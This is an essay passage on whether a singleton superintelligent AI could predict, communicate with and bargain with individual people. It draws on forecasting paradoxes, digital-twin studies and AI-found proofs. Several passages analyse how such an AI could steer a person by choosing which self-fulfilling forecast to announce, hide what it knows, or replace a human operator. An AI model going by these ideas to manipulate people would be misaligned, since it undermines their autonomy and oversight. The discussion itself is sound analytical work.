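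This works only if several things are true. The brain would have to amplify a freebit within seconds or so, since an effect that took a year could hardly count as part of a decision. The freebit must not leave other traces in the surroundings, because an AI could read those instead. It also can't come from a source that an AI could have examined beforehand, such as a laser in the next room. The faint radiation left over from the early universe is a possible carrier, but it set out some 380,000 years after the Big Bang. It also would not reach someone at the bottom of a deep mine, and it would be odd if people became predictable when they went underground.

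Aaronson says he is sceptical of the picture himself. He claims only that it is consistent with known physics and that it would be refuted if scientists learned to predict people as accurately as comets. Even if the picture is right, a choice model would still work for most decisions. He remarks that people must be somewhat predictable, because advertisers and seducers rely on it.

Another of Aaronson's arguments does not depend on quantum mechanics. The operator could base a decision on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name has an even number of letters. A choice model could get such decisions wrong, but a machine that reliably predicted all of them would need her memories and ways of thinking in so much detail that Aaronson sees no practical difference between the prediction and a second copy of her. If he is right, an exact model would have to be an emulation, and the AI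 might owe it some moral consideration.

### Forecasts that people hear

An AI can change what the operator does by telling her its forecast. Making a forecast known can cause it to fail (a self-defeating forecast) or to come true (a self-fulfilling one). The AI can also reveal its forecast through its actions, without saying anything. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, gives the example of an insurer who refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record. The driver realises that the insurer expects another accident, takes more care and never has one.

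The British physicist and brain researcher Donald MacKay drew a philosophical conclusion from this effect in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960). Suppose a scientist knows the complete state of the operator's brain at noon and works out that she will choose tea. That state does not include a belief that she will choose tea. If she heard the forecast and believed it, her brain would be in a different state, and the calculation would no longer apply. The scientist could look for a forecast that takes her belief in it into account, but that forecast would be certain to hold only if she believed it, so she would not be mistaken to reject it. MacKay concluded that she is not obliged to accept any forecast of her choice before she has made it, even if her brain is deterministic.

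The scientist may still be right about the tea. As Aaronson notes, a predictor can seal its forecast in an envelope and let the operator open it after she has chosen. If the forecasts were always right, she would probably find this as disturbing as hearing them in advance. Building on Karl Popper's work, Takács argues that an omniscient predictor is impossible because it would have to predict itself. An AI that only has to predict the operator avoids that problem unless her choice depends on what the AI does next, and in that case it can decide what to do before predicting what she will do.

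Scriven goes further than MacKay, claiming that some predictions cannot be made even in secret. He imagines a chooser who cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option she gets. She has all the predictor's data and can do the same calculations, so she works out what the predictor must have concluded and chooses something else. If the data had implied a particular choice, she would not have made it, so Scriven concludes that true data cannot imply any choice.

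Scriven argues that even a person whom science fully understood could defy a prediction, and he supports this with an experiment on himself. A psychologist announces which way Scriven will turn his head, left or right, and Scriven turns it the other way. Even if the psychologist is only guessing, each announcement has one chance in two of being what an all-knowing psychologist would have said. After ten rounds, the chance that none of them was is less than one in a thousand, so Scriven has almost certainly defied at least one prediction that an all-knowing psychologist would have made. This shows that he can defy an announced prediction, but he could defy a secret one only by working it out for himself.

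Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, point out that Scriven assumes without argument that both the predictor and the chooser can finish their calculations. Each has to follow the other's reasoning, including the other's attempt to follow theirs, so each needs more computation the more the other does. Lewis and Richardson see no reason to believe that both can finish. If only the predictor finishes, it predicts the chooser correctly, but if it can't finish, it has to guess. Any given chooser could therefore be predictable to a powerful enough predictor, though any given predictor could also meet a chooser too powerful for it. Scriven might reply that the chooser could go on calculating for as long as she liked, but if the predictor could do the same, neither would ever stop.

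A singleton AI would have far more computing power than the operator, as well as data about her that she had never seen. She could defy any forecast it announced, but she couldn't expect to work out the ones it kept secret, so she would do better to choose at random. Scriven points out that if someone chooses at random between *n* options, a predictor has only one chance in *n* of being right. If she used a quantum device to choose, no intelligence could improve on those odds. But the AI might well foresee that she would use the device, and few people would choose a husband or a cancer treatment at random just to avoid being predictable.

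Some forecasts come true even though people hear them and react. In 1954, Herbert Simon showed this for elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed it for social events such as price changes. The forecaster has to predict what people will do after they hear the forecast.

Suppose the operator, when told she will vote with probability *p*, votes with probability 0.9 − 0.5*p*. If the AI tells her she is certain to vote, she feels less need to, and the probability falls to 0.4. If it tells her she is certain to stay at home, she takes offence, and the probability rises to 0.9. The forecast is accurate if it equals the probability that she votes after hearing it, so *p* = 0.9 − 0.5*p*, which gives *p* = 0.6. Mathematicians call this a fixed point. The AI can find it before it says anything by working out how she would respond to a first guess, using the answer as the next guess,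 and repeating. From a first guess of 0.9 it gets 0.45, then 0.675, then 0.5625, and the guesses converge on 0.6. One vote would not be enough to test the forecast, but if the AI gave it to a thousand people who reacted as she does, about 600 would vote.

There is always a fixed point if the person's response changes smoothly with the forecast. On a graph of the response as the forecast rises from 0 to 1, the curve cannot start below 0 or end above 1, so it must meet the diagonal line where forecast and response are equal. The response of someone who always defies the forecast jumps instead. If she votes whenever the AI gives her less than an even chance of voting, and otherwise stays at home, her response is 1 for every forecast below 0.5 and 0 for every other forecast. The curve jumps over the diagonal, so no forecast comes true. A gentler contrarian, who votes with probability 1 − *p*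 when the forecast is *p*, has a fixed point at 0.5, but she can't learn from that forecast which way she will go.

Scriven found the same kind of gap in Simon's result. Suppose 52% of voters support a candidate, but some of them, amounting to 4% of all voters, will switch sides if they hear that she is going to win. If the forecaster publicly predicts that she will win, she gets 48% and loses. If he predicts that she will lose, she gets 52% and wins, so no public forecast of the winner can be right. Scriven adds that Simon's method works only while voters don't know what the forecaster knows about how they would have voted anyway and how they respond to forecasts. A singleton AI could probably keep such knowledge from people for as long as it liked.

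A person's response can also have more than one fixed point. Suppose the operator is trying to give up smoking. If the AI tells her she will probably fail, she loses heart and succeeds with probability 0.2. If it tells her she will probably succeed, the probability is 0.8. Forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 would then both be accurate. However well the AI understood her, it could not choose between them from its model of her alone, and would have to decide whether it wanted her to stop smoking.

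## How well do current AI systems predict particular people?

Chaos may rule out an exact model of the power station operator, but a good model of her choices is still possible. The closest thing today is a digital twin, a language model that receives data about one real person and is meant to answer questions as that person would. Market researchers and social scientists hope to question twins instead of paying people to answer. They test the twins by comparing their answers with those of the real people, and these tests are the best evidence of how well current AI can predict an individual.

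### Building and scoring a twin

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built AI twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each person about their life story and their views on current issues, with follow-up questions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey of attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. To make each twin, the researchers gave a language model the person's interview transcript and told it to imitate that person. They then counted how often the twin chose the same survey answers as the person.

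People don't always give the same answer twice, so everyone answered the same questions again two weeks later. Normalised accuracy is the share of a person's answers that the twin matches, divided by the share that the person repeats. If the operator repeats 80% of her answers and her twin matches 68%, its normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 85%.

The first version of the study, from November 2024, reported about 85% on the GSS. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, call this encouraging but point out that outsiders could not get the data or check how far the interviews had already covered the survey questions. For a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview and used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

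| Source of the prediction | GSS answers matched | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin with demographic data only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Someone could reach a normalised accuracy of 75% by giving the same answers for all 1,052 people. The best twin in the table gets about two thirds of the way from that baseline to the consistency of people's own answers. This is real knowledge of individuals, though much less than a score of 92% suggests.

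A twin can also score above 100%, so a score of 100% would not mean perfect prediction. Suppose the operator would answer yes to some question on nine days out of ten. Her answers on two separate days would agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A twin that always answered yes would match her 90% of the time, so its normalised accuracy would be 0.9/0.82, or about 110%.

Some of the twins' success comes from ordinary inference. If a participant mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that he probably has no supervisor at work. According to Park and colleagues, the interviews contain the answers to about one in ten survey questions and provide a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, but they designed the study and collected the data before that.

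### Telling people apart

A twin can come close to a person's answers without capturing what distinguishes her from other people. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people of similar background who rate how little control they feel they have, on a scale from 1 to 7. One answers 2 and the other 4. Twins built from demographic data might both answer 3, while twins built from richer data might answer 3 and 5, respectively. All four twins are off by one point, but only the pair built from richer data correctly shows which person feels less in control.

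Correlation across people measures how well AI twins distinguish one person from another. For a single question, it shows whether people who gave high answers have twins that also gave high answers. Guessing the average for everyone gets no credit, however close that average is to people's answers. The comparison has to be across people because nearly everybody gives higher answers to some questions than to others, and a twin that reproduced only this pattern would correlate well with almost any individual *across questions*. Correlation can still miss errors, since twins that answer 3 and 5 for people who answered 2 and 4 correlate perfectly but are wrong both times. But it tests more strictly than accuracy does whether a twin captures anything specific to the individual.

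Peng and colleagues applied both measures in a "mega-study" at Columbia University. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which 2,058 Americans had answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They invited these people to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 did. The studies measured 164 preregistered outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring by algorithm and willingness to share misinformation. Each person's twin was GPT-4.1 with that person's earlier answers in its prompt. Accuracy measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's, relative to the range of the scale, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833.

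| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| The person's full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic data only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The hundreds of extra answers improved accuracy by 0.002, a difference that could easily be chance. They did improve the correlation, but 0.2 is low. If answers follow a bell curve, someone using the twins to guess which of two people would give the higher answer would be right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Part of the correlation arose because some participants saw different versions of a question, which is why the model that knew nothing about anyone still reached 0.08.

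Peng and colleagues describe five distortions in the twins' answers. First, twins are not individual enough. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of the model with no personal data than to those of the real people. Second, twins stereotype, in that their answers were closer to what a person's demographic data would suggest than to what the person said. Third, they are more accurate for people who are richer, better educated or politically moderate. Fourth, they have ideological biases, and their answers showed more trust in other people and more acceptance of hiring algorithms than their human counterparts' did. Finally, they are too rational and too well informed. Where questions had correct answers, twins tended to give them even when the people did not.

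### Newer models and richer data

LLM digital twins can reproduce the average result of an experiment without predicting how particular people respond. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500 in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* One experiment tested framing, the effect of a choice's wording on what people choose. The wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94. But among people who had seen the same wording, the correlation between their answers and their twins' answers was 0.003. The median correlation across the 12 experiments was 0.028.

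The researchers, from the University at Buffalo, asked whether twins could at least make up for a small shortfall in human participants. Suppose a study needs 1,000 people but recruits only 900. A statistical method can combine the 900 real answers with twins' predictions for other people, and correct for the twins' average error. Even with unlimited twins, this reduces the variance of the estimate by at most the square of the correlation between twins' predictions and real answers. Making up for the missing 100 people would therefore take a correlation above about 0.32, and the highest in the 12 experiments was 0.26. In 500 simulated attempts for each experiment at its original size, the twins never made up for the shortfall.

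Wang and colleagues also tested twins on how Democrats and Republicans rate each other, which should have been easier because knowing someone's party helps predict their ratings. The average correlation rose from 0.190 with GPT-4.1-mini to 0.222 with GPT-5.4. It rose from 0.017 to 0.111 between two Llama models and fell slightly between two Qwen models. Richer descriptions of the respondents moved the group results closer to the human results with some models and further away with others. Peng and colleagues had also found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall than GPT-4.1.

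These models are no longer the best available, and the revised study by Park and colleagues reports better results for a newer one. Given only demographic data, Claude Opus 5.5 matched its own generic answers 75% of the time and the real person's answers 61% of the time. Given the interview and survey answers, it matched the person more often (73%) than the generic answers (64%). The richer data also raised the correlation with people's personality scores from 0.73 to 0.86, compared with 0.95 when people retook the test themselves. It reduced seven of eight statistical distortions by roughly half but did not change the eighth, excessive rationality in the games.

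The better model may explain part of this, but the questions probably matter more. An interview about someone's life and politics helps a lot in predicting how that person will answer a social survey, but the mega-study's questions were mostly about things the earlier questionnaires had not covered. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a study of corporate finance chiefs, found a similar pattern. Twins predicted individual executives' survey answers best when they had the executive's answers to previous surveys, and they predicted first-time respondents' answers poorly.

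The scoring in another recent test seems to have the same weakness as the mega-study's. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) compared models' estimates of people's personality scores with the real scores. The average error was often low, but in many cases the estimates stayed close to what is typical of the population.

### Predicting what people do

Most of this research is about predicting people's answers to questionnaires. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) notes that little is known about how well digital twins perform in real marketing, where a company wants to predict the response to a new advertisement. An AI bargaining with the operator would have a similar problem, since her opinions are only a rough guide to which offers she would accept.

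The economic games in Park's study come closer to such a decision. In one, a player decides how much money to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for twins with demographic data and 0.29 for twins that also had the interview and survey answers. Guessing the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Two hours of conversation therefore gave the model a good deal of information about people's attitudes but nothing that helped it predict how they would divide money. Park and colleagues suggest that people's accounts of their values may not show how they act when money and reputation are involved.

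Observed behaviour might be a better guide. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) recorded a month of phone use by 20 people, about 1,800 hours of screen time. They trained a system to predict a user's next few actions, drawing on its earlier reasoning about that user's habits. A second model rated each prediction from 0 to 1 for its similarity to what the user did, and 17.1% of predictions scored at least 0.5. In one example, a person switches between a cricket match and an experiment's charts, and a predicted sequence that includes both activities scores 0.52 even though it gets most of the clicks wrong.

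Among the system's high-confidence predictions, the share that scored at least 0.5 rose to 26%. An AI that can identify which of its predictions are reliable can make risky decisions only in those cases.

*NextMe-800* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) covers much more of daily life than phone records do. One volunteer wore camera glasses on most days for four months and recorded nearly 800 hours. The researchers turned the video into written descriptions of what the volunteer did, from single movements to whole activities, and added some recordings of six other people. Language models read the 50 most recent events and made three guesses about what came next, and the researchers scored only the best one. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the leading models scored between 0.32 and 0.34 for the next event, while repeating the last event scored 0.19. For the next ten events,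 the models scored 0.18 to 0.19 and repetition scored 0.14.

Surprisingly, a longer history did not help much. When the models had to predict actions lasting a few seconds, including anything from before the last few minutes made their predictions worse. Longer histories improved predictions of larger activities up to a point. A system that could search the person's earlier records did no better overall than models that saw only recent events. According to Meng and colleagues, the models tend to continue a single thread, so they expect a person who is studying to go on studying. But a real person might get up after noticing something on a shelf, which the models could not see because they had only text.

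Both tests compare a prediction with the one sequence of events that happened, so they can penalize a model that correctly estimates how likely each choice was. If the operator makes coffee before checking her messages on half of all mornings, and afterwards on the other half, a good model should give each order a 50% chance. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, argues that a copy of a person should be judged by "climate fidelity", meaning how well it matches the range of things the person might do. By this standard, even the best possible copy would sometimes act differently from the original, because the original could also have acted differently. Measuring this is hard, since each person lives through each morning only once. Researchers could instead collect all the cases in which a model gave an action a 70% chance, and check whether the person took that action in about 70%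 of them.

### Where the errors come from

A twin may fail because of the method, the data or the person's own inconsistency. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) separated these causes more carefully than earlier studies had. They subtracted the average human answer to each question from everyone's answers. If average support for a policy is 60 out of 100 and the operator's is 80, her deviation is 20. A twin that captures her individual views should predict that deviation, not just the average of 60.

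In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, guessing the average answer of other participants was more accurate than using the twins, by between 1.1 and 2.9 points out of 100. But the twins did contain some personal information. In the mega-study, they explained 4.4% of the variation in how people deviated from the average, and almost none when the researchers assigned the predictions to the wrong people.

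Twin-2K-500 participants had answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, so Ahn and colleagues could estimate how much of each person's deviation was stable. They also trained a simple regression on the same personal records the twins had used. The results divide the variation between people roughly as follows.

| Part of the variation between people | Share |
|---|---|
| The twin explained it | 5.3% |
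| The regression explained it but the twin did not | 10.1% |
| It was stable, but neither explained it | 45.8% |
| It changed when people answered again | 38.8% |

The regression explained almost three times as much of the variation as the twins did, so the records evidently contained information about people that the twins failed to extract. This suggests that the twins' method was at fault, but the comparison favors the regression because it learned from other participants' answers to the questions it had to predict, and the twins did not have those answers.

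A further 45.8% could reflect missing data, a weak method or both. Most of the stable variation came from people's views on particular questions, such as a specific tax or product, rather than from a general habit of giving high answers. People's earlier answers to the same questions captured 58% of this question-specific part, but the twins captured only about 10%. The twins did much better on ten questions about support for policies than on the others, even though people's answers were about equally stable in both sets. Ahn and colleagues cannot tell whether the records lacked information relevant to the other questions or the model failed to use it.

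Two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on people's answers captured less of the question-specific part than the original models did. Park and colleagues had more success. They fine-tuned a smaller open model on other participants' interviews and answers to the same survey, and it matched 75.2% of GSS answers, compared with 72.8% for the best twin without such training.

The 38.8% that changed between the two occasions seems to limit only a predictor that cannot tell what caused the change. The operator may support a tax more strongly the day after her road floods, and an AI that knew about the flood could predict some of what these studies count as noise. If the rest is close to random, even a perfect choice model would give the correct odds but get many individual answers wrong.

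### From digital twins to a superintelligence

A singleton AI would have advantages that none of these twins had. It could keep years of records about the operator, compare her with everyone else on Earth and ask her directly for her opinion on a tax. It could also use models built to predict people. Companies train today's chatbots, in a later stage of training, to be helpful and correct, which may make them worse at imitating unhelpful or mistaken people. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) cites a benchmark called Psych-201, on which this later stage consistently made models' behaviour less like that of humans. A low score for a twin is therefore weak evidence that nobody could predict the person.

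The same results give little support to the opposite view, that greater intelligence will by itself bring an understanding of individuals. Between 2025 and 2026, models improved enormously at mathematics and programming, but most of their gains in these tests were small. More data did not always help much either. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each interview, the twins still matched 67.1% of survey answers, compared with 69.4% for the full interview. Either correcting the remaining errors requires a different kind of data, such as records of behaviour, or the models are poor at using the data they have. A superintelligence could remedy either problem, but nobody can tell from these scores how much its predictions would improve.

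A high score would not establish the assumption either, because the assumption is about *any* person and the scores are averages over volunteers. The participants in the largest studies were American adults who agreed to answer questions for hours and had little reason to deceive anyone, and nobody has scores for the people who declined to take part. In the mega-study, correlations were lower on questions where people might want to make a good impression. Under a singleton AI, people might want to make a good impression all the time, or to hide what they would refuse to do. Twins were also less accurate for poorer and less educated people, who probably produce less of the writing that language models learn from.

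## Could it make itself understood to people, and they to it?

An AI could predict what the power station operator will choose without her understanding anything about the AI. But the two could still fail to communicate. The AI might be unable to explain what it is doing and why, or the operator might be unable to tell it what she wants, even if it understood every word she said. Today's language models can already follow most ordinary requests, but a request covers only the choices the speaker had some idea of. If the AI has options that no human has ever thought of, it may not be able to tell from her words which one she would want.

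### Modelling a mind and explaining things to it

A vet can predict how a dog will react to a needle but cannot explain to it what a vaccine is for. Learning more about dogs would help the vet keep the dog calm, but the dog still would not understand the vaccine.

A perfect model of a person might leave an AI in the same position. Suppose the model works like a table that lists every message the AI could send the operator and what she would believe after hearing it. The AI can search the table for the message that brings her closest to the truth. But the table contains only beliefs she is capable of forming. If none of them amounts to understanding the AI's plan, the AI can use the table only to learn in advance that every explanation will fail.

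Explanations also fail for more ordinary reasons. At 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, the operator would need about 23 years to read a billion words, even if she knew every one of them. She may also lack the background, since nobody can follow a proof about quantum computers without knowing algebra. A patient teacher who knew exactly where she was confused could do a lot about both problems, and a person model would be very useful for that. Nobody knows whether there are important ideas that no human could understand, however well taught.

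### What the ants could not understand

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants had somehow made humans serve them. He tells the story through invented memoirs by the humans, who stand for superintelligent AI. In the story, the humans really do what the ants set them up to do, but the ants can't give good directions because their concepts are too limited.

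In one memoir, the humans get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten an ant colony, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the animals right next to the ants to spear them immediately. Sometimes an anteater eats a lot of ants first, which saddens the humans. The ants would consider this worse than having no humans around, but nobody can explain it to them because they cannot grasp what an anteater farm is. Conitzer thinks people might never understand what a real superintelligence had done to them, whereas in the familiar story of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, they could at least see afterwards what they had done wrong.

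In another memoir, the humans may study whatever they like but may only inform the ants, much as some researchers propose to build an AI that only answers questions. They eventually tell the ants where food and predators are, though some ants still cannot escape predators they know about. Then a deadly fungus arrives. The humans understand it but cannot explain infection to the ants, who are helpless. In a further memoir, the humans may act, but only in ways that ants could recognise. They steer infected ants away from the colony but may not develop an antifungal, so many colonies collapse.

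The last memoir is about communication from the ants to the humans. The humans now have spaceships and want to use them as the ants would wish. Asking the ants is hopeless, so a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences interprets their behaviour and the little they can communicate. After some controversy, it decides that they would probably like some ants to travel at close to the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for those ants and they see other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, since an ant that could understand such a journey would no longer be much like an ant. The council could instead maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but it would then be acting on its own view of what is good for ants.

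Conitzer concludes that the ants have no completely satisfactory way to direct the humans, and that many current approaches to aligning AI would fall short for an AI as far above people as people are above ants. He does not think the problem is hopeless. He has doubts about his analogy, since ants and humans both evolved but people build AI. He may also have missed some better arrangement.

A superintelligence might understand each subject only about as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime of study with help from AI. People could then still usefully weigh in on its decisions. One reason to expect this, which Conitzer finds fairly plausible, is that language and culture let human understanding keep growing. But he sees no reason to be confident that people could come to understand everything important. He points out that a century after physicists developed quantum mechanics,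 people still lack a good intuitive understanding of it.

### Why people may be better placed than ants

Ants signal mostly with chemicals. A trail can lead to food, but no ant can use trails to define a new signal. People can build new concepts out of old ones. Nobody in 1900 had heard of penicillin, but a doctor at the time could have understood "a substance from a mould that kills the germs and spares the patient". This difference also matters for bargaining. Katja Grace has argued that the main reason people don't trade with ants is that they can't talk to them.

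People can understand even the anteater farm, because firefighters have been caught lighting fires to put them out. If an AI told the operator that it was arranging the dangers it rescued her from, she would know what it meant. Conitzer himself says that no human can give an example of an option that humans could never have conceived, so this doesn't refute him, but it does mean that his memoirs cannot show that such options exist.

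Quantum mechanics is not clear evidence for his side either. Physicists may lack an intuitive picture of it, but they can calculate what a laser will do. Patients who know no physics can decide whether to have laser eye surgery, as long as someone tells them the risks and how well they are likely to see afterwards.

People can also carry out procedures that they do not understand. Alan Turing's 1936 analysis of computation started from a person working with pencil and paper. Given enough time and paper, such a person could in principle carry out any program that a computer can. A human chemist could follow a recipe for a drug even if nobody had explained to her how it worked, whereas Conitzer's ants could never have followed a recipe for an antifungal.

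### Teaching grandmasters a machine's ideas

Chess offers a direct test of whether people can learn concepts that a machine discovered. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero became far stronger than any human by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could detect many human chess concepts in its neural network.

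In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not have. When AlphaZero considers a position, it compares many possible continuations. The researchers recorded its network's activity along the continuation it preferred and along worse ones. They then searched for a pattern of activity that was at least as strong in the preferred continuation as in a worse one at every step. They represented this pattern as a vector *v* with as few nonzero entries as possible, such that *v*·*z*⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻, where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the network's activity in the preferred and the worse continuation. They treated each such vector as a candidate concept.

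A useful concept should be teachable, so the researchers tried to teach each candidate to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions involving that concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on new ones. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also dropped 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games could account for them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games. Fewer than 2% survived both filters. Many rejected candidates were probably ideas that players already knew, or fitted only a single position, so this figure doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

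The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named the concepts or explained them in words. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move.

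| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke its opponent into advancing a pawn one square, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance left the opponent's king slightly exposed, which allowed AlphaZero to give up its queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later and still have the better position. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost. Chess players were familiar with every element of the plan, but not with this combination of them.

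With four participants, the study is only a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues say. The grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves, and there was no comparison group that studied unrelated puzzles. Chess is also a favourable case because both sides share the board, the rules and the aim of winning. The operator and a singleton AI might share much less, and she is unlikely to know as much about what the AI is explaining as the grandmasters know about chess.

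Still, the method suggests a way to teach people concepts that existing words don't capture. Schut and colleagues note that any description of a new concept in ordinary language will make it resemble old ones, because words come with existing ideas attached. The grandmasters made progress from examples alone. To teach the operator to recognise a new kind of turbine fault, an AI might do better to show her twenty cases than to define it.

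### Proofs that people had to catch up with

Mathematics provided a harder test in 2026, when AI systems began to solve famous open problems faster than people could read the solutions. One was the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. When a quantum computer looks up only a few bits of its input, a low-degree polynomial gives the probability that it answers yes. According to the conjecture, if this probability varies much between inputs, some single bit has a noticeable average effect on it. An ordinary computer can look up that bit, then the next most influential one, and so on until it can estimate the probability. For yes-or-no questions, this rules out an enormous quantum advantage on most inputs.

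*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) describes the research system that produced the proof as a group of instances of an unreleased Anthropic model. The instances proposed ideas, tested them and supervised one another. The proof assistant Lean, which checks every logical step, has verified the result, but such a check doesn't show people why a theorem is true. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* reports that Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, wrote that he considered the proof correct but did not fully understand it.

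Four specialists then worked through the proof with the help of Anthropic's public models. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) arranges it in four main steps and connects each to earlier work. The proof relies on "fractional certificates", which researchers already used. A fractional certificate gives each bit of an input a weight, so that changing any set of bits changes the polynomial's value by no more than their combined weight. The proof uses these weights and an inequality to show that some bit must be influential. The inequality was new to the specialists even in a simpler special case. So the machine had found something new that people could state in terms they already had.

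Blanc and colleagues' version is simpler than the original, but its result is weaker. The original guarantees an influence proportional to *V*^(5/2)/*d*⁶, where *V* is the polynomial's variance and *d* its degree, while theirs guarantees only *V*⁸/*d*¹². For a polynomial of degree 10, the change in the power of *d* alone makes the guarantee a million times weaker. This does not matter for the conjecture, which allows any fixed powers. But if an AI simplified its reasons so that the operator could understand them, it might lose something that mattered to her.

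The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was much harder to read at first. The conjecture concerns certain systems of equations in which some assignment of values satisfies 99% of the equations. It says that even finding one that satisfies 1% is as hard as the hardest problems in the class NP. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, quotes messages that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, sent on the night OpenAI released the proof. She had worked on the problem since about 2009, but she found the paper impossible to read without AI help and called its main construction "alien craziness". She then studied it with GPT-6 Astra and several colleagues, including the man who posed the conjecture. A little over three weeks after the release, she was giving talks that explained the construction as a new kind of code.

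Both cases fit the more modest superintelligence that Conitzer considers, whose ideas gifted people can understand with effort and help. They are weaker evidence about a superintelligence much further beyond people. People had posed both problems, so they understood the questions before they saw the answers, and the models had learned from human mathematics. A superintelligence's reasons might involve questions that no one has thought to ask.

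People would also run out of attention long before the AI ran out of ideas. The Unique Games proof was one of 372 results that OpenAI released on the same day, and Aaronson wrote the next day that people understood almost none of them yet. Later that month he reported another major result while researchers were still struggling to digest the first ones. An AI that constantly produced such results could explain any one of them to a few experts, but people would never catch up with them all.

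### Which messages could cross a wide gap

Warnings need the least common ground. "Leave the building before noon" can save the operator even if the AI cannot explain what will happen to the building. But a warning is useful only if she can act on it. Conitzer's ants, for example, knew where the predator was but still could not get away.

Offers can also be simple if both sides of the bargain concern things she already understands. She can decide whether to keep the turbines running until spring in return for free electricity for her town. Deciding is harder if the AI's side of the bargain has effects she cannot grasp. Ants, for example, might gladly accept protection from anteaters without being able to ask where the anteaters came from.

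By following an AI's instructions, a person can produce results far beyond her understanding. But if the AI tells her to open a valve for twenty seconds and the valve jams, she cannot work out what to do instead unless she knows what the valve was for. An AI that gave orders without reasons would have to stay in touch with her or foresee everything that could go wrong.

It is much less certain that a superintelligence could get its full reasons across to people. The proofs suggest that experts can recover much of a machine's reasoning, especially with another AI as a tutor, and could then pass a simpler version on to the operator. She might understand that version perfectly, but it could leave out the consideration that decided the matter.

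If an option were beyond human concepts, the AI could only describe the option's effects. It might tell a woman that she would live for centuries and never again care about her children, and she could have an opinion about that. But the AI would have to choose which effects to mention, so its honesty would be important. Her answer would apply only to the description, which would leave out any effects she could not understand.

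Her own messages to the AI have similar limits. "Stop" and "leave the hospital's power on" are clear enough, though she can say "stop" only if she notices that something is happening. "Look after my town" leaves nearly everything to interpretation. The AI could ask her about any decision that affected something she understood. For other decisions, it would be in the position of Conitzer's council and would have to rely on its own idea of what was good for her.

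## What could it gain from talking to people?

An AI that could make itself understood would still need a reason to speak. If it does not care about people for their own sake, it would talk to them only as a means to something else, which it might also be able to get in other ways. To keep a power station running, it could persuade the operator, replace her with a machine or do without the electricity. To find out what she thinks of a new tax, it could ask her or consult its person model. Talking is worthwhile when its benefits, minus its drawbacks, exceed what the AI would get from the best alternative. The drawbacks include anything the AI has to give her in return, the wait for her answer and the risk that she tells someone else.

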